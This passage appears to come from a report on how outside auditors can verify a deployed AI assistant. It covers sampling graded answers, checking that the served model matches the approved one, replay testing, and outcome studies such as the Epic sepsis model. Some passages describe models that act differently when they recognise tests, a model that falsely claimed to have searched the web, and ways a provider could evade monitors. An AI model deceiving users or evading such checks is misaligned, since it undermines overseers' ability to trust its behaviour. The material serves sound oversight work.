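The sample now gives a usable figure for disability questions, and the overall estimate is slightly more precise than one from 800 answers chosen at random.

Risk-weighted selection makes suspicious items more likely to be sampled. Financial auditors do something similar when they sample large invoices at a higher rate than small ones. The agency's auditor could use an automated grader to find suspicious answers. This would also combine a few human labels with many automated ones. In the earlier example, the grader flagged 18,000 of the million answers. If experts grade 300 of these and 1,000 of the others, each graded answer from the flagged group represents 60 flagged answers, and each from the other group represents 982 unflagged ones.

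| Group | Answers | Graded | Wrong in the sample | Answers that each graded one represents | Estimated wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18,000 | 300 | 135 | 60 | 8,100 |
| Not flagged | 982,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 982 | 1,964 |

The estimate is about 10,060 wrong answers, or 1.0%. The experts graded only 1,300 answers, but the estimate is about as precise as one from 4,500 randomly chosen answers. The method remains valid if the grader is poor, because experts also check answers it passed, but a poor grader saves less work.

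Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the answers that the grader didn't flag. The experts found two errors in a sample of these answers, which is consistent with about 240 to 7,100 errors in the whole group. Finding one more would have raised the estimate by 982. An auditor who graded only flagged answers would avoid these jumps, but would have no evidence about what the grader missed.

The simpler correction from the section on drift, which adjusts the grader's overall rate by its average difference from the experts, would make the estimate here slightly less precise than the experts' grades alone. This is because the grader disagrees with the experts on about 1.2% of answers, counting both missed errors and false alarms, which is more than the 1% of answers that are wrong. When errors are rare, the grader seems more useful for deciding which answers the experts should read.

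### Several answers from one conversation

An auditor may prefer to sample whole conversations, because a grader often has to read the earlier questions to understand an answer. But answers from the same conversation tend to be right or wrong together, so five answers from one conversation give less information than five from different ones. For example, if the assistant misunderstands a claimant's age at the start, every later answer may be wrong.

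The usual correction multiplies the sample size by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of answers per conversation, and ρ is the correlation between the results of answers in the same conversation. With five answers per conversation and a correlation of 0.2:

1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8

The smallest sample for the accuracy limit then rises from 299 answers to about 540, or 108 conversations. If the auditor ignored the correction and graded 299 answers from 60 conversations, those answers would be worth only about 166 independent ones. Finding no errors would show that the error rate was below about 1.8%, not 1%. If the correlation were 1, the four extra answers in each conversation would add no information, and the auditor would need 299 whole conversations.

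The correction is an approximation, and the auditor has to estimate the correlation from earlier data. The auditor can avoid the correction by selecting individual answers at random from the whole log, because nearly all of them will come from different conversations. Which method is faster depends on how long the grading takes. If a whole conversation takes 20 minutes to grade and a single answer with its context takes 10, the 108 conversations take 36 hours and the 299 single answers take about 50.

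A single cause, such as an outdated savings limit in the database, can also produce errors in several conversations. A random sample of individual answers from March is still valid, because each affected answer is as likely to be selected as any other.

### Why sampling rarely works for severe harm

Random sampling suits the accuracy limit because wrong answers are common enough that an auditor can tell a good system from a bad one by grading one or two thousand answers. But a sample of that size can barely test the severe-harm limit of ten dangerous answers in a million.

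Grading the 299,600 answers needed for the severe-harm limit would take about 50,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 30 people. Because this is a large share of the month's million answers, an exact calculation that assumes no answer is graded twice reduces the number to about 259,000, which is still far too many. Even with a sample that size, an assistant that gave half the permitted amount of dangerous advice would usually fail.

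*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) covers safety-critical software, such as aircraft controls that must fail less than once in a billion hours. It shows that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program, and then sees it run for some time without failure, should give it only an even chance of running for the same time again without failure. By this reasoning, an AI system that has gone a month without giving dangerous advice has only an even chance of going another month without doing so.

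Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take over a million years on average to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

The agency's limit is much less demanding than this, since it allows a dangerous answer about every three days. The agency also has plenty of real use to examine, but failures are hard to recognise because someone has to read an answer to know that it was dangerous. Butler and Finelli found that fast testing could make very low failure rates measurable for some slow systems, but they also cautioned that checking whether an output is correct often takes much longer than producing it.

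Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the question about 20 years later and thought their basic message was still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether to trust the test oracle, which decides if an output is correct. For the agency, the oracle is the grader. An automated grader could read all million answers, but with only ten dangerous ones a month, the agency couldn't reliably measure how many the grader misses. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the common belief that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget.

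One way to address the problem is to combine testing with earlier evidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a method for self-driving cars in which assessors state only the prior confidence they can justify. The method then uses the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement.

Suppose tests of the agency's safety filter justify 80% confidence that the assistant gives dangerous advice at most once in a million answers. With no failures in the sample, the method reaches 95% confidence in the 1-in-100,000 limit after about 173,000 answers. With 90% prior confidence, it needs about 83,000. (This 95% is a probability that the claim is true, whereas the 95% in the zero-failure formula describes how often the test would catch a system at the limit.)

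The savings are large, but grading 83,000 answers would still take nearly 14,000 hours, and most of the confidence comes from the filter tests. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice.

Auditors can also look where failures are most likely. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a programming textbook, describes a bug that appears in 1% of test runs. A targeted test that raises this to 30% reduces the runs needed for 99% confidence from 458 to 13. The agency's auditor could search the log for answers that mention medicines and, if there were 2,000, have experts read them all in about 330 hours. This would probably find more dangerous advice than any random sample the agency could afford. But under ISA 530, results from one stratum apply only to that stratum, so a clean result for the 2,000 medicine answers would not cover the other 998,000.

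## How can an outsider check that the system in service is the one that was assessed?

An outsider can compare the system's outputs with those of the assessed version, get a signed statement from the hardware of what it is running, or take a sample of answers and recompute them or check proofs of them. Commitments and tamper-evident logs support these checks by making it possible to detect later changes to what the operator approved and recorded. Most methods can cover a model's weights (its trained parameters), but many miss the prompts, filters, routing and tools around it.

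The hypothetical benefits agency has an approved-version rule because even a sound assessment is no evidence about a system that has since replaced the assessed one. The change can be as small as an edited system prompt, which a check of the weights alone would miss. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) recounts three incidents in 2025 when the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. xAI, which makes Grok, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

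The agency's auditor works from outside the agency, which is itself outside the vendor that runs its model, so what each can check depends on the access it has. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish black-box access (questions and answers only), grey-box access (some internal values as well) and white-box access (full access to the model's internals). The *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* still lists how to tie deployed systems to evaluated ones as an open question.

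### Comparing outputs

If the model is open-weight (anyone can download it), an auditor can run an authentic copy and compare its answers with the vendor's. Two copies of the same model still give different answers, because language models generate text partly at random. So the auditor needs to know whether answers from the two sources differ more than answers from a single source do.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, checked whether two sources were serving the same model by comparing their answers to 25 prompts, with an average of ten answers per prompt from each source. They measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where both had the same token (a word or part of one). From these counts they calculated the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two sets of answers that is also used to detect drift. With false positives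 limited to 5%, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as a hidden watermark or quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money.

A study in summer 2024 tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models, at less than $1 per service. The outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Chance would explain only one or two of these differences.

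A difference doesn't prove that the provider swapped the model, since honest providers also choose their own temperature settings and default prompts. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) recalibrated two earlier tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, to tolerate such choices. With 200 requests and short answers, neither recalibrated test could detect a service that secretly used a cheaper model for 10% of its answers.

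Their own method has three steps:

1. Score each answer by how surprising it is under the claimed model.
2. Adjust one temperature setting for the whole batch until the scores centre on zero. This removes most of the effect of the provider's settings.
3. Count the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising, and raise an alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce.

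An audit of 200 requests costs less than $0.16 and also needs two to eight minutes on a graphics processor (GPU). Across 26 honest services, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. The chance of detection depends heavily on which model the provider substitutes. The next table shows results for a service that claims to run Qwen3.8-27B but uses another model for 10% of answers.

| Substitute | Detected, short answers | Detected, long answers |
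|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from a third party | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The bottom row is discouraging for the agency, because a vendor is more likely to swap in a neighbouring release than a competitor's model under the same product name. The test can also react to prompts. When a service added its own system prompt, the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones.

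Both methods need an authentic copy of the model, so the agency can't use them if its vendor keeps the weights secret. They also rely on the provider treating test questions like any others. The other test that Mei and colleagues recalibrated comes from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which acknowledges that an informed provider could reroute the prompts most likely to expose it.

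### Detecting a change without a copy of the model

The agency can compare a secret model with itself at an earlier date. The cheapest method uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token in reply and record the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the researchers repeat the request and compare averages:

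S = average over tokens of |mean log probability now − mean log probability before|

They then shuffle the results, as in the drift test, to see how often chance alone produces an S this large.

Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing. In experiments with small changes to open models, the method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 92% of the time. Over more than four months, it found 37 suspected changes among 189 commercial services. The researchers couldn't confirm them because two of the providers they contacted declined to give details and two didn't reply. Only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned log probabilities.

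*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using only its output. The method uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which the two most probable next tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, a model normally picks the most probable token every time, but when two are tied it sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which it always picks the same token.

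The researchers found border inputs for 78% of 131 services. Hourly checks with five of these inputs, each sent three times, would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The researchers also checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The provider's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which a service was redirected from one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

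False alarms can still accumulate. If two tokens are exactly tied, three repeats of a prompt will all return the same token by chance a quarter of the time. This happens for all five prompts at once in about one in 1,000 checks, so an agency that checked every hour and treated it as an alarm would get about nine false alarms a year. Chauvin and colleagues avoided most false alarms by counting only changes that lasted at least four days, but this rule also excludes a real change that lasts only an hour.

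These tests are a cheap way for the agency to watch its vendor, but they are weak evidence that the vendor is following the approved-version rule. An alarm may only mean that the vendor has installed new chips. Sending the letter "x" won't reveal that someone has switched off a filter for medical questions. The agency also has to trust the vendor not to identify the test requests and send them to the old model.

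### Commitments to weights and settings

A commitment is a short code that fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. The vendor runs the file through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a code of fixed length, and publishes the code. With a secure hash function, nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same code. If the vendor later changes one weight, or the agency changes one word of its system prompt, the new file has a different code. If a text is short enough for outsiders to guess, the owner adds a secret random value to it before hashing.

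The agency could commit to its whole approved configuration by listing the hashes of the system prompt, filters, routing rules, tool definitions and database, then hashing the list. It would need a new, dated commitment whenever it updated the benefit rules. It can't hash the vendor's secret weights, so the vendor has to supply that hash.

Many proposals commit only to the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a commitment that also covers hidden prompts, number formats and the rule for choosing tokens. Separate models, such as an external filter, need their own commitments.

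Commitments are easy to produce, but they don't show what is running, because an agency could publish the right code and run a different system. Outsiders also have to trust that the code came from the version the assessor tested. One way to establish that link is to prove the test results cryptographically. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) develops proofs that a private model with fixed weights achieved its reported evaluation results.

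### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation can connect a commitment to a running machine. It is a signed statement from a secure chip about the software it is running, and has nothing to do with an accountant's attestation report. It usually works as follows:

1. The server loads the software into a secure enclave, a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read or alter.
2. The chip hashes the software as it loads.
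3. The auditor sends a random number. The chip signs this number and the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old statement.
4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved one.

The auditor doesn't need to see the weights, and the comparison has no statistical error rate. But Song points out that everyone has to trust the chip maker's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as timing or power use. The method also works only on particular GPUs, not on Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) see secure enclaves as a possible route to provable model integrity, with trade-offs between security, performance and adoption by providers.

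The hash covers only what the chip measures. If the server fetches its system prompt from a database after it starts, the agency can change the prompt without changing the hash, unless the measured software checks the prompt too. A filter on another machine needs its own attestation. A vendor could also keep one attested server for auditors and send the public's questions elsewhere. To prevent this, the enclave can sign every answer with a key that never leaves it.

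### Re-computing a sample of answers

An auditor with the weights, full prompt and settings can rerun the approved system and compare its answer with the deployed system's. The answers may differ even if the systems are the same, because computers round numbers differently depending on the chip and on how many requests they process together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same input produced 80 different answers, even though the model always chose the most likely token.

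Their method uses the random seed that the provider used to choose its words. The auditor feeds the finished answer back into the model and, for each token, calculates:

gap = score of the token the auditor would choose − score of the token the provider chose

Each score combines the model's preference for a token with random noise generated from the seed. If the provider followed the specification, the two tokens are usually the same and the gap is zero. Rounding could cause a gap of 0.1, but many large gaps suggest that the provider used a different model or different settings.

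When the provider was honest, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the original model from a version with weights reduced to 4 bits. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one model, the method couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the honest comparison runs came from different types of chips.

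For the agency, suppose the auditor re-computes three 100-token answers from every hour in March, or about 2,200 in all. About 300 tokens an hour would be enough to detect a heavily quantized model even if it ran for only one hour. Pooling the whole month's tokens could hide such a short change. With a 1% false-positive rate, the 744 hourly tests would produce about seven false alarms, which the auditor could investigate by re-computing more answers from those hours.

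The auditor can also include the approved prompts, filters and routing rules in the re-computation, but a provider may refuse to share the weights or seed. Some methods instead compare fingerprints of the model's internal values, and Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit weights this way with only two tokens. However, a provider could pass this check by writing any text it liked and running it through the approved model, because matching fingerprints show that the model processed the text but not that it generated it.

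### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. In AI, the aim is for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026).

To construct a proof, the provider expresses the model's calculation as a large set of equations and commits to the intermediate values. The verifier checks random combinations of the equations. If the provider has changed a step, these checks almost certainly fail. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, estimates the chance of a false proof passing at about 1 in 2¹⁰³.

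The practical problem is the overhead of producing proofs, though it has fallen quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026) reports a 70- to 95-fold overhead for FlashProve in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

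| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 400.7 billion parameters | About 32 billion parameters |
| Slowdown | 70–95 times | 41–50 times |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What a proof covers | One token by default | The whole reply, including random choices |
| Proof size | About 19 MB | 106–477 MiB |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The slowdowns aren't directly comparable because each is measured against a different baseline. FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply, but by a looser criterion. Sable's proofs gradually leak the weights, and about 19,000 of them would reveal a secret model completely, so Solberg intends Sable for open-weight models.

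Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. At that price, proving all the agency's million answers would cost $64,000 a month, while proving the 2,200 sampled answers would cost about $140.

Both systems produce proofs about a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. In Solberg's tests, that version's top-ranked next token matched the original's only 86.3% of the time. A proof about the whole-number version is not evidence about the original, so the agency would have to assess and serve the whole-number version.

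Song's design would let providers keep their ordinary software by proving only a random sample of the calculations behind each response. But by default, a provider could skip almost half of the computation or replace almost half of the tokens in every response and still pass. Lowering these thresholds to 10% would make proving take about 6.6 times as much work. Song's demonstrations so far use much smaller models than FlashProve's. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that takes even less work. The provider commits to the calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals randomly chosen parts. Such a sparse check is more likely to miss a change that affects only a few values.

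With a full proof, outsiders no longer have to trust the provider or the chip maker, but they still have to trust the cryptography and the checking software. FlashProve's developers used a proof-checking language to verify the protocol but only tested the programs that implement it.

### Tamper-evident logs

Logs can show which version ran at each moment, provided nobody has rewritten them. In a hash chain, the code for each entry depends on the entry and on the code before it. A toy formula shows how this exposes a change:

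new code = last three digits of (previous code × 31 + version number)

Suppose version 12 is approved, but the agency runs version 13 from 11:00 to 12:00. Someone later changes the 11:00 log entry to "version 12" to hide this.

| Entry | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00, version 12 | 0 × 31 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 11:00, version 13 | 12 × 31 + 13 = 385 | 12 × 31 + 12 = 384 |
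| 12:00, version 12 | 385 × 31 + 12 = 11,947, so 947 | 384 × 31 + 12 = 11,916, so 916 |

An auditor who received the code 947 at noon can detect the change because the altered log no longer gives that code. Without this outside copy, the agency could alter the log and recalculate every code undetected. A real system uses a secure hash function because, with the toy formula, anyone could find other entries that give 947.

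A Merkle tree makes single entries faster to check. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and repeats this until only one code, the root, is left. If the log holds a million answers, the auditor can check that one of them belongs to it using the root and about 20 other codes. The operator should send the root to the auditor before the auditor chooses which answers to re-compute. Otherwise the operator could replace the chosen answers with new ones from the approved version.

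Both structures take little computing power, but they protect only what the operator wrote down. If the server records "version 12" while running version 13, the chain preserves the false entry. It also can't reveal answers that the operator never logged, so the auditor still has to check completeness against outside records.

### Which changes each method would catch

The approved-version rule covers the whole system, so the agency's auditor has to consider more than a swapped model.

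| Change | Comparing outputs | Proof covering only the weights | Attestation of the model server | Re-computing with the full approved configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor substitutes a cheaper model | Often detects it | Detects it | Detects it if the server signs each answer | Usually detects it |
| Staff shorten the system prompt | Sometimes detects it | Misses it | Detects it if the chip measures the prompt | Detects it if answers change |
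| Staff disable the medical filter | Detects it if a test question should trigger the filter | Misses it | Misses it if the filter runs elsewhere | Detects it if the sample includes a question that the filter should block |
| A tool returns last year's payment rates | Detects it if a test question uses the tool | Misses it | Misses it if the tool runs elsewhere | Detects it if the auditor also re-runs the tool with approved data |

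For the agency, the most practical combination is probably a commitment to the full configuration, a log whose root goes to the auditor every hour, and re-computation of a few answers from each hour. If the vendor won't provide its weights, it would have to supply attestation or proofs for the model, while the auditor re-runs the parts that the agency controls. Without the vendor's cooperation, the auditor can only compare outputs, which can't rule out deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues require auditors to rule it out at the highest of their AI Assurance Levels.

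### The approved system can still break its limits

Even if all these checks succeed in April, the agency could still break its accuracy limit because the approved database contains the old savings limit. A zero-knowledge proof would confirm that the approved model produced the wrong answers. The approved-version rule could also delay the repair, because the agency has to approve the corrected database before using it.

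## Which tests are needed when the records are not enough?

An auditor needs to run tests when the operator's records have gaps, when they can't show whether an answer was right, or when a failure is too rare to turn up in a sample. The auditor can repeat the operator's evaluations, replay recorded questions, pose as a user, search for dangerous answers, follow up on what happened to people, or plant faults to see whether the monitoring catches them. All of these produce evidence that the operator didn't select. But a test always differs somewhat from ordinary use, and most of the ways a test can mislead come from that difference.

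### Repeating the operator's evaluations

In re-performance, the auditor independently repeats a check that the operator's staff have done. Suppose the hypothetical benefits agency tested its assistant on 500 questions and reported four wrong answers. The auditor can first regrade the 500 stored answers. If the auditor finds nine wrong, the two graders are applying different standards or one of them is making mistakes. The auditor can then put the 500 questions to the assistant again, which tests the system as well as the grading.

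The second step can give a different score even if the agency did everything properly. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, warn that the same evaluation of the same system can give different scores on different days, and that a provider may quietly update the model in between. Seven wrong answers instead of four could easily be due to chance, but fifteen probably couldn't.

Re-performance mainly tests the accuracy limit, because 500 questions are far too few to test the severe-harm limit. It can mislead because it repeats the evaluation's weaknesses. If the agency's staff adjusted the assistant until it did well on those 500 questions, the auditor will get the same inflated score. The auditor can check for this by writing a few hundred new questions of the same kind and comparing the scores.

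### Replaying recorded questions

In a replay, the auditor sends real questions from the log through the deployed system. This helps when the original answers are missing, or when the agency has changed the system and wants to know how the new version handles old questions. A replay provides evidence about whether the system meets the accuracy limit and, when the auditor compares the answers with those of the approved version, whether it complies with the approved-version rule.

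Replaying March's questions in April can't prove what the assistant said in March. If the savings limit rose on 1 April, the auditor has to grade the new answers under the new rule or restore the March database first. Recorded follow-up questions also may not fit the new answers. For example, "How much would I get?" makes no sense if the assistant has just said that the claimant isn't eligible. If the assistant can submit claim forms, a careless replay is riskier still, because it could submit the same form twice.

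Developers have started to use replay to predict how a new model will behave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four OpenAI releases, after removing identifying details. They worked as follows:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations and keep everything up to that point.
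2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Use another model to grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use.
4. Fix the predicted rates, then measure the real rates in the same way after release.

For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests of this sort reuse prompts that have caused trouble before, and they cover only banned content. On the categories that both methods covered, replay predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts, which is little better than chance. For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay where it was under the previous model.

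The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4 and compared the results with its real behaviour. Most of the error came from differences between the replay environment and the live service. Without those differences, the largest error for any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

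An auditor without access to private conversations can use public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent OpenAI data. Even the smaller error is too large to verify compliance when the operator only just meets the limit. If a replay gave an error rate of 0.7% for the agency's assistant and was wrong by a factor of 1.75, the true rate could be 0.4% or 1.2%.

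Replayed conversations have the advantage of looking real. When asked to tell tests from real use, a GPT-5.2 detector classified at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional evaluations as tests. It classified only about 5% of real conversations as tests, and a similar share of replayed ones. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so a good result on obvious test questions deserves less weight than the same result on questions that look like ordinary use.

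### Asking questions as an ordinary user

The auditor can also contact the assistant through the website and by telephone, as a claimant would. These test cases pass through every part of the service, including speech recognition, filters and routing, which a replay might bypass.

Test cases also provide a good check on the log. If the auditor asks 100 questions by telephone and can find only 97 of them in the agency's records, the log is incomplete. To test the approved-version rule, the auditor can include questions that the approved filter should block. For the accuracy limit, test cases can reveal specific faults but give a poor estimate of overall accuracy, because an auditor who knows benefit law doesn't write like a worried claimant. The results can also be too favourable if the agency recognises the auditor's account or telephone number.

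The agency should exclude these questions from its monthly figures. A few hundred extra answers hardly affect an error rate based on a million, but an auditor trying to provoke dangerous advice could produce more than ten cases in an afternoon and make the agency appear to break its severe-harm limit.

### Searching for rare, severe failures

For the severe-harm limit, the auditor can search the log and also send the assistant, say, 5,000 messages from imaginary claimants who ask whether stopping a medicine would help their claim. One dangerous reply proves that the assistant can give such advice, and the agency should fix the cause. That reply doesn't prove a breach, because the limit allows ten such replies a month.

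The auditor also cannot use the result to estimate how often the system gives dangerous replies in real use. If 40 of the 5,000 replies are dangerous, that is 0.8% of the replies to messages designed to cause trouble, and real claimants may rarely write such messages. The poor predictions from OpenAI's difficult prompts illustrate this problem. If none of the replies is dangerous, the auditor has learned only about the kinds of message that somebody thought of.

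Replaying real questions many times comes closer to measuring how often the assistant gives dangerous answers. Suppose 2,000 of the month's questions mention medicines. The assistant's answers vary at random, so the auditor replays each question 50 times and gets 100,000 answers. An automated grader that catches 80% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones might flag about 1,160, which experts could read in about 190 hours. If they confirm 160 dangerous answers, the total is about 160 ÷ 0.8 = 200, or 0.2% of all the answers. At that rate, the 2,000 questions would produce an average of four dangerous answers a month.

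Reading the 2,000 original answers shows how many were dangerous in March. The replay estimates how many to expect from similar questions, which is more useful for judging next month, because a system that averages four dangerous answers could produce one or eight by chance. But the estimate leaves out the other 998,000 questions. Williams and colleagues accept a similar weakness in their method, since a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

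### Following up real outcomes

Sometimes the best evidence about an answer is what happened afterwards. The auditor can check answers against the agency's later decisions on claims, but these leave out people who never applied, so the auditor can also telephone a sample of users who agreed to be contacted. Outcomes provide evidence about the accuracy limit, and also about the severe-harm limit, because a claimant may mention having stopped a medicine. However, the auditor can't tell from outcomes which version of the system was running.

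The best-known example comes from medicine. Epic Systems' hospital software includes a model that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the model when it was tested at the University of Michigan. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) checked it against what had happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays.

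The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who doesn't. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709 of 2,552). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

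Much of the gap came from the definition of a correct prediction. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to the official one and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition wasn't the clinically meaningful one. An operator that relies on a vendor's accuracy figure can have the same problem even if the vendor reported the figure honestly.

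Later studies supported the finding. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled results covering 922,754 patients and found an AUC of 0.65, with large differences between hospitals. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

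In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can adjust using their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it through 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests, so this time the developer's figures were fairly accurate. The new version also outperformed the original at every site. Yet more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

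Most alerts could be wrong even when the AUC was good. When Wong and colleagues set the alert level to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The score needed for this ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few. The AUC also changed with the unit of measurement. At Emory Healthcare, it was 0.90 when the researchers judged each hospital stay as a whole, but 0.76 when they judged every score separately.

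Outcomes can also be misleading when the system influences them. In this study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered antibiotics and tests for infection. An alert might prompt them to order both, and so help create the evidence that it was right. Wong and colleagues thought the effect was probably limited, since sepsis rates hadn't changed and an earlier model had already been sending alerts. The agency should watch for the same effect, because if its staff consult the assistant when they decide claims, their decisions will tend to agree with it even when both are wrong.

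### Registries for medical imaging

A registry makes outcome follow-up routine by collecting results from many sites. The American College of Radiology (ACR) introduced one, Assess-AI, in 2024 for AI that reads medical images. According to the ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, each site submits the AI's result and the radiologist's written report on the same scan, without the patient's identity. A language model extracts the finding from the report, such as whether the radiologist saw bleeding in the brain. The registry then calculates how often the AI and the radiologist agree, and compares the site with similar sites and with the country as a whole.

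This comparison is useful because a single hospital can't easily tell whether its rate of disagreement is normal. The American College of Radiology (2026) lists 12 uses the registry covers, including neck fractures and collapsed lungs, and says that sites can investigate disagreements locally. It has also approved guidance that asks sites to test AI before using it, monitor it for drift and define rules for stopping it. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that only four health systems were fully live, with dozens more in preparation. In the interviews for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, ten participants weren't monitoring their AI at all, often because it was still in early validation.

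An AI result can agree with the radiologist's report and still be wrong. ACR calls the extracted finding "surrogate ground truth" because a language model inferred it and may have made a mistake. Such mistakes could be common. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025), nine language-model agents looked for bleeding in the reports of 29,766 head scans, and the best AUC was only 0.78. Language models have done much better in other tests on similar reports, so a registry has to measure their accuracy on its own reports. The radiologist can also be wrong. If the AI misses five bleeds and the radiologist, perhaps reassured by the AI, misses two of them, the registry will count those two as agreement.

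Even accurate results may not help patients. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a Prospective CT Study Reveals About Adjunctive AI for Triage* describes a study in which AI support for detecting bleeding in the brain did not make radiologists more accurate, and their reports on scans that showed bleeding took slightly longer on average.

### Testing the alarms with planted faults

An operator may support its promise by arguing that its monitoring would have set off an alarm if there had been a serious problem. An auditor can test this claim by causing problems on purpose, but few people seem to do this. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool. Forty-five gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine had evaluated the monitoring in live use.

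The auditor shouldn't give real claimants wrong answers, so each fault has to go somewhere harmless.

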